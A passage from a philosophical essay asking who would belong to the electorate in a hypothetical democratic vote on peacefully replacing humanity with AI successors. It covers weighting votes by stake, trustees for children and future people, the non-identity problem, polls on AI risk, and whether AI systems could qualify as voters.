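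Like Lagerspetz, some other writers would give no vote to people who only stand to gain. Bengtson (2021) collects several examples in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*. Johan Schaffer says that the all-affected principle is usually understood to concern burdens and not benefits, and Whelan thought its purpose was to let people protect themselves against costs. Ben Saunders finds it far from obvious that people need a vote before someone does something good for them.

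Bengtson argues that the reasons people give for the principle don't support this asymmetry. One reason is that a vote lets people protect their interests, and missing a cure sets back a person's interests just as catching the disease does. The other is that a vote lets people govern themselves, and a person has less control over her life when her neighbours decide without her whether she gets a benefit, however pleasant it is.

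The asymmetry would bias a vote on replacement, and it would also be hard to apply. Saunders qualifies his remark by assuming that the recipients recognise the benefit as a benefit. Voters would disagree about whether replacement is a benefit, so organisers would have to decide who the winners were before excluding them.

Bengtson's own support for the principle seems limited, though. In *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, published the same year, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) questioned why being affected by a decision should give anyone a right to a say in it. If it does not, then standing to lose from a decision does not give anyone a right to vote on it either.

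### Should the young have more votes than the old?

With invented numbers, the effects of replacement on five living people, compared with continuation, might look like this:

| | Own life | Children and grandchildren | Projects | Benefits | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl of 10 | −3 | −5 | −3 | +3 | −8 |
| Woman of 30 who wants a child | −2 | −8 | −2 | +3 | −9 |
| Father of 50 | −1 | −4 | −3 | +3 | −5 |
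| Childless woman of 85 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Childless AI investor of 60 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +5 | +6 |

The young have more at stake in a peaceful replacement mainly because they would grow old after the last birth and because they have not yet had children. Peaceful replacement would not shorten anyone's life, so the years a person has left are the wrong measure of their stake. Weighting votes by those years would give a woman of 20, with about sixty left, nearly seven times as many votes as a woman of 80, with about nine.

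Age is a rough guide even to that. If the woman of 85 had grandchildren who wanted families, and this added −4 to her net effect, it would change from +1 to −3, and she would have three times the weight on the other side. Old people may also care a great deal about what outlasts them, since they have often spent decades on it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that only people who have no children and are past child-bearing age can be assumed to have no direct genetic interest in future generations. They add that assuming such people have no moral interest either would be insulting and might be self-fulfilling. Giving childless pensioners a smaller vote on humanity's future would come close to making that assumption.

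Parents have a stake in their children's lives, but an official should be careful not to count the children's losses twice. If a trustee already votes for the girl of 10, the extra weight on her father's vote should reflect only how her losses affect his own life. Adults who want a first child may have more at stake than parents who don't want more children.

Wealth can make replacement better or worse for a person. Savings and pensions are useful only if people or machines still produce things to buy, so owners of AI companies would be better placed than people with ordinary pensions. Poor people in countries without pensions often depend on their children in old age, and would lose that support unless machines replaced it. A rich person who hoped to leave a foundation or a family fortune would lose the people it was meant for. The investor in the table would gain (+6), but by less than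 the woman who wants a child would lose.

The table also shows a problem with the weighting formula, which is based only on the net effect. If AI medicine were worth 11 to the 10-year-old girl instead of 3, her gains and losses would cancel out and she would have no vote, even though replacement would change her life more than almost anyone else's. Under the argument from outcomes, this is acceptable because she would be equally well off overall either way. The argument from autonomy supports giving her a vote, because she should have some control over this sort of decision.

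Giving all adults equal votes and representing children separately would probably be fairer than weighting adults' votes by age. It would still shift power towards the young, and officials would not have to estimate whether a particular pensioner cared about the future. However, a childless adult with little at stake would have as much power as a woman hoping for a baby.

### Children and their trustees

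Roughly 2.4 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people are under 18. If each child had one vote, cast by a trustee, trustees would cast about 29% of all votes. If each child had two and a half votes, trustees would cast a majority and could decide the result by themselves. Who appointed the trustees would then matter more than how adults voted.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey justify a minimum voting age partly because they think letting children exercise a right before they are competent is riskier than making them wait a while after they become competent. A capable 15-year-old loses little by waiting in ordinary elections, because she can vote in the next one. She could not make up for missing a vote on replacement, so the case for letting teenagers vote is stronger here. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule for partly competent people, she could cast part of her vote herself.

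A trustee voting for a five-year-old has a harder job, because nobody knows whether the child will want children or care about anything that outlasts her. The safest course would be to protect the options she might want later, which usually means voting against replacement or for delay. She could vote for herself in thirteen years, but there would be other five-year-olds by then, and postponing the vote again would only repeat the problem. A vote would exclude no children only if it were held at least 18 years after the last birth, when it would be too late to matter to most people.

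A trustee who favoured replacement could argue that young children would adapt, since they would grow up expecting to be the last generation. If Scheffler's reply about expectations is right, they would not adapt. Even if they did, it would be odd to treat their contentment as proof that they had lost nothing, since they would have been raised to want less.

### Attachment to the human species

Many people with no children and no long-term projects would still be dismayed by the end of humanity. It is unclear whether their dismay gives them a stake or is only a preference about other people's lives, like disgust at what a neighbour reads.

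What living people have at stake depends partly on what they value about humanity. Biologists declare a species extinct when its last member dies. Finneron-Burns's later article *'Humanity'* (2024) argues that this does not capture what philosophers seem to mean by human extinction, partly because many of them build their reasons for valuing humanity into the definition. Someone who values humanity for its reasoning or its kindness has little reason to object if AI successors reason better and are kinder. Scheffler thinks the survival of people who share our values is only part of what matters. He believes most people also want human beings as such to survive, even though later generations will have values that people today would not welcome.

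Other theorists hold that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to basing the case against extinction on such values. Either way, final value would not give voters a personal stake. It would give every voter a reason to oppose replacement, but it would not make the loss larger for those who recognize it.

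An attachment to humanity's survival is most like a nosy preference when it concerns whether other people have children. *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration* accepts the lesson of Nozick's suitors, who are affected by a woman's choice of husband but get no vote on it. By the same reasoning, a man who wants the species to continue has no claim on his neighbour's decision about whether to have a baby. His attachment could still give him a say over the successors, since building them is not a private choice.

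Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle would filter out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. A successionist might call a preference for humans this sort of prejudice. But a wish for one's own group to continue is not usually a wish to harm another. Few people think it offensive for Icelanders to want there to be Icelanders in two hundred years. The filter would more plausibly exclude a hateful wish for AI beings to suffer or be destroyed.

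Attachment to the species seems to be a real stake for someone who has built a life around it, as a historian or a priest may have done. It is much closer to an opinion for someone who thinks about it only when polled.

### What the polls have asked

No poll published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include a question about whether people would accept AI gradually and peacefully replacing humanity. The closest polls are about danger, and nearly all of their respondents are American adults.

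Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Earlier that month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found in October 2025 that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if developers did not build in proper safeguards.

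People can hold such beliefs without giving them much weight. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Concern also varies with politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals' lives did not come to depend that much more on humanity's future in three years, so concern is a poor measure of stakes.

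Two other surveys come closer to measuring attitudes towards AI taking over. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports one that ran online from 5 July to 1 August 2026. Its sample was not random, though the researchers set quotas and reweighted the answers to match the population. The report's title is its main finding, which is about handing control to AI more than replacing humanity with it.

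The other survey, by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), asked about the morality of creating AI. It found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. But 64.4% agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Many Americans apparently accept the creation of AI while expecting it to blur the boundary of their species, but that does not mean they are willing to give up the species.

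How a question is put also seems to affect the answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, whereas 58% of Blue Rose's respondents said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, a choice with no middle option. Pollsters asking about replacement would face the same problem, and would have to specify whether people could still have children, who would care for the last generation, and whether AI would bring the same benefits if humanity continued.

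## Whether future human beings belong to the demos

Living people would exist whichever way a vote on replacement went, so officials can at least compare how they would fare under each option. Most people who might be born after the vote would exist only if replacement lost, so for them one side of the comparison is missing. Philosophers disagree about whether that puts them outside the demos or makes them its most important members.

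Tännsjö states the difficulty as an argument against the all-affected principle. He had never seen anyone spell it out, though he thought that much of the literature was trying to avoid it:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part in decisions made now.
4. So the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

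The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the principle must reject one of the other claims. Some theorists say that future people can take part through representatives. Tännsjö instead denies that political decisions affect them. If he is right, living people could vote on replacing humanity without any democratic duty to include later generations. But he was writing about policies such as nuclear waste disposal and does not mention AI.

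### Who would exist either way

Tännsjö borrows three terms from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist. Necessary people will exist whichever way a decision goes. Actual people are those who will live, given what we and others decide. Merely possible people would have existed only if the decision had gone the other way.

Decisions can plainly affect necessary people, but Tännsjö thinks hardly anyone born more than a couple of generations from now will be one. His reason is the non-identity argument, which Thomas Schwartz made in 1979 and the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. An economic policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore who has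 children with whom, and when. Parfit thought it plausible that three centuries after a community chose one policy over another, nobody alive in it would have been born under the other, even if one policy raised living standards only slightly.

A referendum on whether humanity should continue would quickly change who is born. Couples everywhere would hear the result, and many would bring forward, postpone or abandon their plans to have a child. Within a year or two, few of the children conceived would also have been conceived under the other result.

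Children already conceived on polling day are the main exception. Women give birth to about 130 million babies a year, so roughly 100 million of the pregnancies under way at any moment will end in a birth. The vote might change whether some of these pregnancies continue, but most of the children would be born whatever the result, which makes them nearly necessary people. They have as much at stake as any newborn, since they would be among the last human beings to grow old. It would be arbitrary to let a trustee vote on behalf of a baby born the day before the referendum but not on behalf of one born the day after.

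Suppose that births tail off over the five years after a vote for replacement. A girl conceived in the fifth year might be the last person alive, and she seems to have a stronger complaint than anyone. But if the vote had gone the other way, her parents would have had a different child or none. Tännsjö would say that she owes her existence to the decision. As long as her life is worth living, continuation could not have been better for her, because she would not have existed. On his view, she would therefore have had no claim to a vote on replacement.

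Tännsjö allows that a few actions can harm people who live much later. In his example, someone hides a can of poisoned food and a stranger eats from it generations later. Hiding the can does not change who is born, so the stranger would have existed anyway and is worse off because of it. He thinks that large political decisions are never like this. The only necessary people in the distant future, meaning those who would exist whatever was decided, would live somewhere so isolated that the decision made no real difference to them.

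Tännsjö's argument is convincing for a tax or an energy policy, but replacement would have to reach everyone. The Sentinelese live on an island in the Indian Ocean and refuse contact with outsiders. They would not hear the result of a referendum, so roughly the same children might be born there for decades whichever side won. But replacement would not be complete until the islanders had died out too, so somebody would eventually have to stop them having children, or do something worse. The children born before then would be necessary people, and the vote would affect them enormously. Very few people live in such isolation, but these children's claim to belong to the demos holds even if Tännsjö is right about everything else.

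### Whether missing out on existence counts

If replacement won the vote, people who might otherwise have been born later would never exist, so they would be merely possible people. Tännsjö finds it hard to believe that we affect people by not creating them. He imagines a choice between a future with no people, one with a few extremely happy people, and one with many moderately happy people. Nobody would protest in any of these futures. The first has no one in it, and the moderately happy people could not have been happier, because their alternative was not to exist.

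He then considers a future full of miserable people, who might well ask why anyone had created them. He argues that even they would not have been better off if nobody had, since they would not have existed. Creating them may still have been wrong, but not because it made their lives worse than they would otherwise have been.

Arrhenius's difference test gives the same answer if officials treat the well-being of someone who never exists as undefined rather than zero. A woman who would be born in 2150 has some level of well-being if humanity continues and none if it is replaced. If officials use zero anyway, her stake becomes the entire value of her life. That would be larger than the stake of almost any living voter, since peaceful replacement would take away only part of what makes a living person's life good.

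The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom non-existence is worse than a good life. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* replies that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and that the premises remain highly problematic even after the logic is repaired. It also argues that we can explain our obligations about having children "without letting merely possible beings into the moral club". This matters for a vote on replacement because living people could then have a duty to keep humanity going without owing it to anybody who could claim a vote.

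Parfit came to hold a position in between. Parfit (2017) discusses a principle on which one outcome can be better than another only if the other would have been worse for someone. On this principle, it would not be better for more people to exist with lives worth living, because never existing would not have been worse for them. Some people find that plausible, but far fewer can accept that it would also not be better if, instead of one group, an equal number of different people existed with much better lives. Parfit therefore favoured a wider principle that recognises existential benefits, on which we benefit someone by causing them to exist with a life worth living, even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

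This makes the demos depend on the result. If continuation won, billions of people would eventually receive an existential benefit from the vote, and those who stand to gain from a decision have as good a claim to a say as those who stand to lose. If replacement won, these people would never exist, so none of them would have been left out. The town rubbish dump raised the same puzzle. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. Here that would admit all the human beings who would benefit from continuation and, by the same reasoning, AI successors who would benefit from replacement.

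Other views in population ethics would give future people a weaker or one-sided voice. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer argues that the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness in a life gives us only a reason that permits us to create it. Pummer is writing about moral reasons, not votes, but a trustee who followed this view could object to continuation on the grounds that future people would suffer, and could never demand it on the grounds that they would be happy. Since any long human future would contain a great deal of suffering, trustees for future human beings might argue mainly for replacement.

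Some writers accept the non-identity argument and its unwelcome consequences. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) argues that accepting the conclusion that choices of this kind are not wrong is more satisfactory than any attempt to escape it. The legal scholar Gregory Scott Crespi (2011) applies the argument to public policy. He holds that we have no ethical obligations to generations so distant that our choices will have changed the identity of all their members, because they would endorse any policy their existence depended on.

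In *Non-identity*, the political scientist Michael Rose (2019) objects that this argument "always sanctifies the current status quo", whatever its moral qualities. He also doubts that a policy causes a person to exist merely because the person would not have existed without it, since the parents had some choice too. He adds that political representation has never been about particular individuals. A parliament considers the interests of farmers or tenants in general, without asking which of them a policy caused to exist. Future people will need clean water whoever they turn out to be, so somebody can represent that need now.

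Tännsjö had met a similar objection about nuclear waste at conferences and rejected it. He says that each future person with a life worth living must be glad that we disposed of the waste as we did, and that they can hardly share a common interest that none of them holds individually. Rose's argument seems stronger in the case of nuclear waste, because an official can protect the water of whoever comes along without determining who that will be. But this reply does not extend to replacing humanity, because people who never exist have no unmet interest in existing. Once humanity had ended, an office for future generations would have no one to protect. Rose's argument would therefore justify representing future people in almost every long-term decision except whether to replace humanity.

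### Laws that would bind the last generation

Under the all-subjected principle, the question is instead whether today's voters can bind people who are not yet born. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that "generations cannot rule one another" because a later majority can repeal any law it inherits. He concludes that the unborn need no representatives.

Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, answers that generations overlap. Children born just after a law passes spend much of their lives under it, outnumbered by the people who were alive when it passed. They can repeal it on their own only once people born after its passage are a majority, which takes a few decades in an ordinary country. If births ended within five years of a vote for replacement, those born after the vote would not be a majority until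 the youngest of them were about 80. They could then repeal the replacement law, but they would be too old to have children.

Bengtson adds that we can be paternalistic towards people who do not exist yet. In his example, a state that already has enough soldiers requires everyone born after a certain date to do a year of military service at 19, because it thinks the discipline will be good for them. He argues that such a law subjects future people to a decision and gives them a claim to take part in it. A law that forbade the last generation to have children, to spare those children a lonely life, would similarly give a claim to anyone born despite the ban. It would not give one to people whose births it prevented, since the law would never apply to them.

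A third approach reaches a similar conclusion. Relational egalitarians think that democracy is valuable because it is part of living together as equals, which suggests that people who are socially related should make decisions together. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice...*, show that the status of future people then depends on what a social relation requires. If it is enough that one person can communicate with another, we are related to people living twenty years from now, because we could leave them a letter, but if both must be able to communicate, we are not. Even if one-way communication is enough, only children born in the last few years before replacement would qualify, because the people whose births it prevented would never exist to read a letter.

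### Ten billion happy lives or eleven billion poor ones

Tännsjö concedes that we can stretch ordinary language and say that we benefit people by giving them good lives and harm them by giving them terrible ones. He calls this fanciful and says we may then be just as fanciful about how to represent them. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Under policy A, ten billion people will live very happy lives in the future. Under policy B, eleven billion other people will live lives barely worth living.

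Suppose also that future people have representatives who can ask their constituents' opinion of the choice. If the government chooses A, the representatives report that ten billion people are pleased. If it chooses B, they report that eleven billion people are pleased, because each of them prefers a poor life to none and would have had none under A. The representatives can ask only the people whom the chosen policy brings into existence, so they will report approval of any policy that gives those people lives worth living. Their reports therefore cannot help anyone choose between such policies.

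The same test is even less useful for deciding whether to replace humanity. If humanity continued, the representatives would report approval from everyone who came to exist, and if it did not, they would have no human constituents whose views they could report.

The government could instead appoint representatives for all the possible people, including those it will decide not to create. With one vote each, B would win by eleven billion to ten, which Tännsjö thinks is a worse answer than saying that the government may do as it likes. Weighting the votes by stakes corrects it, if we measure each stake from not existing at all. To see the sizes involved, let a very happy life be worth 100 units and a life barely worth living be worth 1, and let the priority for the worse off be the square root:

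| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Future people | 10 billion | 11 billion |
| Value of each life | 100 | 1 |
| One vote each | 10 billion | 11 billion |
| Votes weighted by stake | 1,000 billion | 11 billion |
| Weighted, with priority for the worse off | 100 billion | 11 billion |

Now A wins the weighted vote easily, but B would win if it had more than 1,000 billion people. If the weights also gave priority to the worse off, B would need only a little over 100 billion. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Tännsjö accepts this conclusion and has defended it elsewhere, but many philosophers do not, and they would be reluctant to build it into an electoral system.

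Whether to count possible people matters more for replacement than any of these refinements. If the ten billion people of policy A had votes weighted this way, each of the 8.3 billion people now alive would need a stake of about 120 in favour of replacement to outvote them, which is more than an entire very happy life is worth on this scale. Representatives of AI successors could claim votes on the same basis.

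### Representatives whom nobody can dismiss

Existing proposals for representing future people are more modest. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested in 1983 that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, who would have the power to make law, and Andrew Dobson took up the idea in 1996. Lawrence and Reder (2025) consider proxies at the international level, where a vote on replacing humanity would have to take place.

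Tännsjö objects that these people would not be representatives in the usual political sense, because their constituents could never hold them responsible. Kavka and Warren had compared them to lawyers who act for an estate or for unborn beneficiaries of a trust, but Tännsjö does not find the comparison convincing in a discussion of democracy.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would be less troubled that future people cannot dismiss a trustee, because they ask only that a trustee be likely to take correct account of someone's interests. A five-year-old cannot dismiss a trustee either, but other people can do it for her. She can also grow up and denounce a trustee who let her down. If a trustee for future human beings betrayed them by voting for replacement, and replacement won, they would never exist to complain. The trustee would answer only to living people, some of whom wanted that result.

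Such trustees would also seem to have little to deliberate about. Unless they expected human life to become miserable, they would presumably always vote for continuation, so their seats would only raise the threshold for replacement. If they held a third of all the votes, a majority for replacement would require more than three-quarters of the votes of the living. A constitution could require three-quarters directly, and people could debate that figure openly without having to agree that merely possible people have interests.

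Other institutions would give future people some protection without a vote. Theorists have proposed an ombudsman and a rule that would let a minority of legislators defend future people's interests. In a version of this rule that Bengtson adapts for the dead, a third of legislators could delay a bill or demand a referendum on it. The right to delay would be particularly useful for an irreversible decision.

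Thomas Jefferson's rule would also be useful. He wanted every law, including the constitution, to lapse after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. Rose rejects this for constitutions because they give later generations institutions for governing themselves. He prefers what he calls "reflective paternalism", in which living people accept that they will shape later lives and try to leave later people able to decide for themselves. A decision to replace humanity leaves no institutions for later human beings, so his objection to the 19-year limit does not apply. If a vote for replacement lapsed after 19 years, everyone who was a child at the first vote would be an adult at the second, and many would still be young enough to have children.

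*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* uses the idea of taking turns to rethink what citizens owe to those who come later. Applied to replacing humanity, the idea supports living people's authority over their own affairs but limits what they may do with it. An official with a fixed term may run an office badly, but would not usually be entitled to abolish it before the next holder arrived. A supporter of replacement could answer that the office would pass to AI successors, or that there is no next holder to wrong if nobody else is ever born.

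The lawyers in Kavka and Warren's comparison also act for the dead, and Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues that the all-affected principle gives the dead a claim to take part. Decisions can affect the dead if events after a person's death can harm them or change their legal position. Steve Jobs, for example, received 141 patents after he died, so a decision about patent law affects him. Unlike future people, the dead had a chance to say what they wanted, and Bengtson suggests that people could write in their wills how a trustee should vote for them. Almost nobody has left instructions about AI successors, but many people have left books, churches and family businesses that they hoped others would keep up. Bengtson's argument needs only a change in legal position, but a claim based on these hopes would depend on posthumous harm. Bengtson says most philosophers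 accept that such harm is possible, while Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people who are asked about it are inclined to deny it. Bengtson aims to show what the principle implies and does not recommend giving votes to the dead. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen treat the view that the dead should not vote as a considered judgment and quote Jefferson's remark that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", though they add that the living may still have to consider the interests of the dead.

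### Whether the whole electorate can stand in

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the whole electorate represent future generations, arguing that nearly every voter has a genetic or moral interest in how they fare. This is reasonable for a decision about pensions or carbon emissions. Voters may be selfish or short-sighted, but hardly any want future generations to do badly.

The argument is much weaker when the vote is about whether anyone should come after the voters. Someone who votes for replacement has considered having descendants and decided against it, so we can no longer assume they have the interest that was supposed to qualify them as a trustee.

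The proposal also has an arithmetic problem. If every voter has one vote and receives an equal extra share on behalf of future people, all the totals rise in proportion and the result stays the same. If votes depend on stakes, the extra shares can reverse the result, as the children's votes did. Suppose that the same 60 supporters have a stake of 1 each, the 40 opponents have a stake of 3 each, and there would be ten future people for every voter, each with a stake of 8 against replacement. Every voter then casts 80 extra votes, and replacement passes by 4,860 to 3,320, so votes meant to protect future people would help to prevent them from existing. The more future people there would be, the closer the result comes to a headcount of living voters.

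A supporter of replacement could defend casting those votes that way. If Tännsjö is right, people who never exist lose nothing, so a voter who ignores their loss has represented their interests correctly. This defense is consistent, but it implies that people who never exist have no stake in the decision, and under the proportionality principle they should not have generated any votes. If they do have a stake, supporters of replacement are the wrong people to vote on their behalf. The proposal fails for this decision in either case, though it may be the best available for most others.

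### Voting for the right answer

Tännsjö still thinks it would be wrong for living people to dispose of nuclear waste in a way that gave later people poor lives. He thinks the explanation must come from a moral theory on which an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, such as his own total utilitarianism. Someone with this view could think both that ending humanity would be a terrible mistake and that no future person has a right to vote against it.

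Adding up the interests of the people affected cannot reveal this sort of wrong. Tännsjö therefore turns to the epistemic model for decisions about the future, as he did for choosing founders. The purpose of the vote would be to find the morally correct answer, so future people would need no representatives. He adds that giving possible people votes in proportion to their stakes in being alive would make democracy an instrument of total utilitarianism. He would not mind that, but he recognises that many others would.

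The epistemic model works only if there is a correct answer, voters can be brought to look for it, and they do better than chance on average. All three conditions are doubtful for a vote on replacement. Some people deny that there is a correct answer about how many people should exist. Voters would find it hard to ignore their hopes for their own families or their shares in AI companies. And with billions of voters, even a slight average tendency towards error would make the wrong result almost certain. Tännsjö defers the question of how to make such a vote reliable.

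Treating votes as attempts to find the truth, rather than as protection for interests, would also change who deserves influence. A teenager who wants children would no longer have a stronger claim than a childless man of 90, because it shouldn't matter how much either of them has to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey firmly reject extra votes for experts when people's interests conflict, but allow that better-informed people might have more power in a purely epistemic vote. In a vote on AI successors, the best-informed people would include those building them.

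Replacement seems to call for both kinds of vote. Living people have interests that a fair procedure should add up, but those interests do not settle the moral question of whether the human future should happen. Organisers could not tell from a single ballot whether a voter was reporting a personal loss or a moral judgment, so they could hold two votes, one asking people how replacement would affect their own lives and one asking whether it would be right, and go ahead only if both came out in favour. That would protect living people from a majority that thought it right to sacrifice them. It would protect future human beings only as far as living voters believed it would be wrong to prevent them from existing.

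## Whether AI beings belong to the demos

People born after a vote on replacement would have interests like everyone else's, but we can't assume the same of AI beings, whether existing systems or the successors that a vote for replacement would create. We need to know what sort of being can have a claim to any say before asking how much say AI beings should have.

### Patients and agents

In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that the all-affected and all-subjected principles cannot settle on their own whether AI beings belong to the demos. Both principles describe a relation between a decision and an individual, and almost anything can stand in that relation. A dam affects a river, for example, but few people think the river should vote on it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore add conditions that others usually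 leave unstated, concerning political patients and political agents. A political patient is a being whose own interests count when we decide who belongs to the demos. A political agent is a being able to form political judgments and act on them, which a newborn baby, though a patient, cannot yet do.

Without a condition of patiency, the all-affected principle would include far too many things in the demos. A chess program is designed to win, so a law banning it would frustrate its goal. The philosopher John Basl calls such interests "teleo interests", because they come from being organised towards an end. If they were enough for a vote, existing AI systems would qualify, but so would viruses, which are organised towards making more viruses. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that only psychological interests should count, and those require some sort of mental life.

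One possible requirement for belonging to the demos is autonomy, the capacity to form and pursue a plan for one's life. This would fit present voting rules quite well because it excludes small children, and it would admit an AI that could make such plans. But Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg point out that a test of patiency determines whose interests count as well as who votes, so requiring autonomy would imply that small children's interests deserve no political concern. They think it more plausible to require only a capacity for conscious experience, which admits children and many animals. In 2022 they judged that existing AI lacked this capacity.

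The all-subjected principle applies only to agents, because a decision cannot bind something that cannot act. On the loosest reading, being bound means having legal duties, so an AI would need only legal personality, which a legal system can give to almost anything. India and New Zealand have treated rivers as legal persons, and Saudi Arabia has granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. On this reading, lawmakers could add an AI to the demos or remove it by changing its legal status.

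A stricter reading also requires the ability to follow the law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic rules, which found compliance hard to guarantee because the rules are sometimes vague or in conflict. They still expected future systems to manage it. The strictest reading requires the ability to recognise the law as legitimate. Most people avoid both murder and stepping off tall buildings, and the behaviour looks similar from the outside. But someone who avoids murder because it is illegal accepts the law's authority, which is different from taking account of gravity. Accepting authority takes moral judgment, and the two theorists are unsure whether any AI will ever have it.

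They conclude that members of the demos must be both patients and agents. People defend the all-affected principle because a vote gives control, which only an agent can exercise. They defend the all-subjected principle because it protects freedom, and only a patient has an interest in being free. A machine that could suffer but not make judgments would not qualify, nor would one that reasoned well about justice but felt nothing.

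A test that requires both patiency and agency is too strict if those who fail it get no representation, since babies would fail it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule that a trustee should act for those who cannot vote is a better model. Under this rule, patiency would be enough to give a being a claim to representation, but it would need agency to cast its own ballot. A machine that could suffer but not judge would therefore have a trustee.

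Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think a machine that felt nothing could have a claim to membership too. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who counts anyone with two "moral powers" as a full member of society: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They also think a sentience test would be insulting, since nobody can prove their own sentience to a determined sceptic. If citizens who felt more ranked higher, a person with unusually dull emotions would be a lesser citizen, which they call "ghastly".

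The argument that a being can be a person without feeling anything would weaken a common objection to replacement, that successors who felt nothing would have no claim to anything. But a being can be a person without having much at stake in a particular decision. To weight its vote by its stake, officials would still have to decide how a life without experiences can go better or worse for the one living it.

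### Sentience and agency in current systems

Researchers disagree about whether any current AI system is sentient, though most doubt it. The best-known method for assessing this starts from scientific theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues used five such theories to derive 14 features to look for in an AI. They concluded that no system of the time was conscious, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

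The method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware they run on. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) adopts the same working hypothesis. Some scientists instead tie consciousness to living bodies, which would rule out all current AI. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that even theories that allow for machine consciousness may differ on whether a given system is conscious.

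Researchers have tried to combine theories of consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports that the evidence weighs against consciousness in the language models of 2024. That evidence is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and on some views of consciousness it favors consciousness in the language models. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes that current systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that is not obvious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a minority argument that AI agents built on language models may already satisfy global workspace theory, a leading theory that identifies consciousness with information being made available throughout a mind.

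An election official could not find out whether an AI system has feelings by asking it. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of reports of feelings, so a model can produce such reports without having any feelings. A developer could also train its models to claim or deny feelings, depending on whether it wanted them to vote. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed specialists, whose median estimate was that 11.5% of digital minds would falsely claim to have no subjective experience.

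The evidence of agency is stronger. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it shows that language models have a good analytical grasp of moral norms, which makes the 2022 doubts about rule-following look dated. But they find the models "deeply inconstant" in applying those norms. They also call it fanciful, for now, that a system could pursue a conception of the good over something like a human lifetime, though systems can work on specific tasks for longer and longer. They don't expect the moral powers to emerge spontaneously, and think developers would probably have to build them deliberately. An AI company could therefore have some control over whether its systems qualified to vote.

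### What the law allows

Countries do not let AI systems vote in public elections, and some American states have passed laws to stop them becoming legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature sent its governor a bill the next month that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

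*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI, as well as in land, bodies of water and astronomical objects. Cody Maynard, who sponsored an Oklahoma bill to deny AI personhood, said in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". That comparison is fair for a spelling checker, but it would be a poor one for a machine that could suffer, which the laws would also cover. In News From The States, a philosopher and a human rights lawyer who oppose a bill in Ohio accept that today's systems are probably not sentient, but object to excluding every future system, however much like a person it might be.

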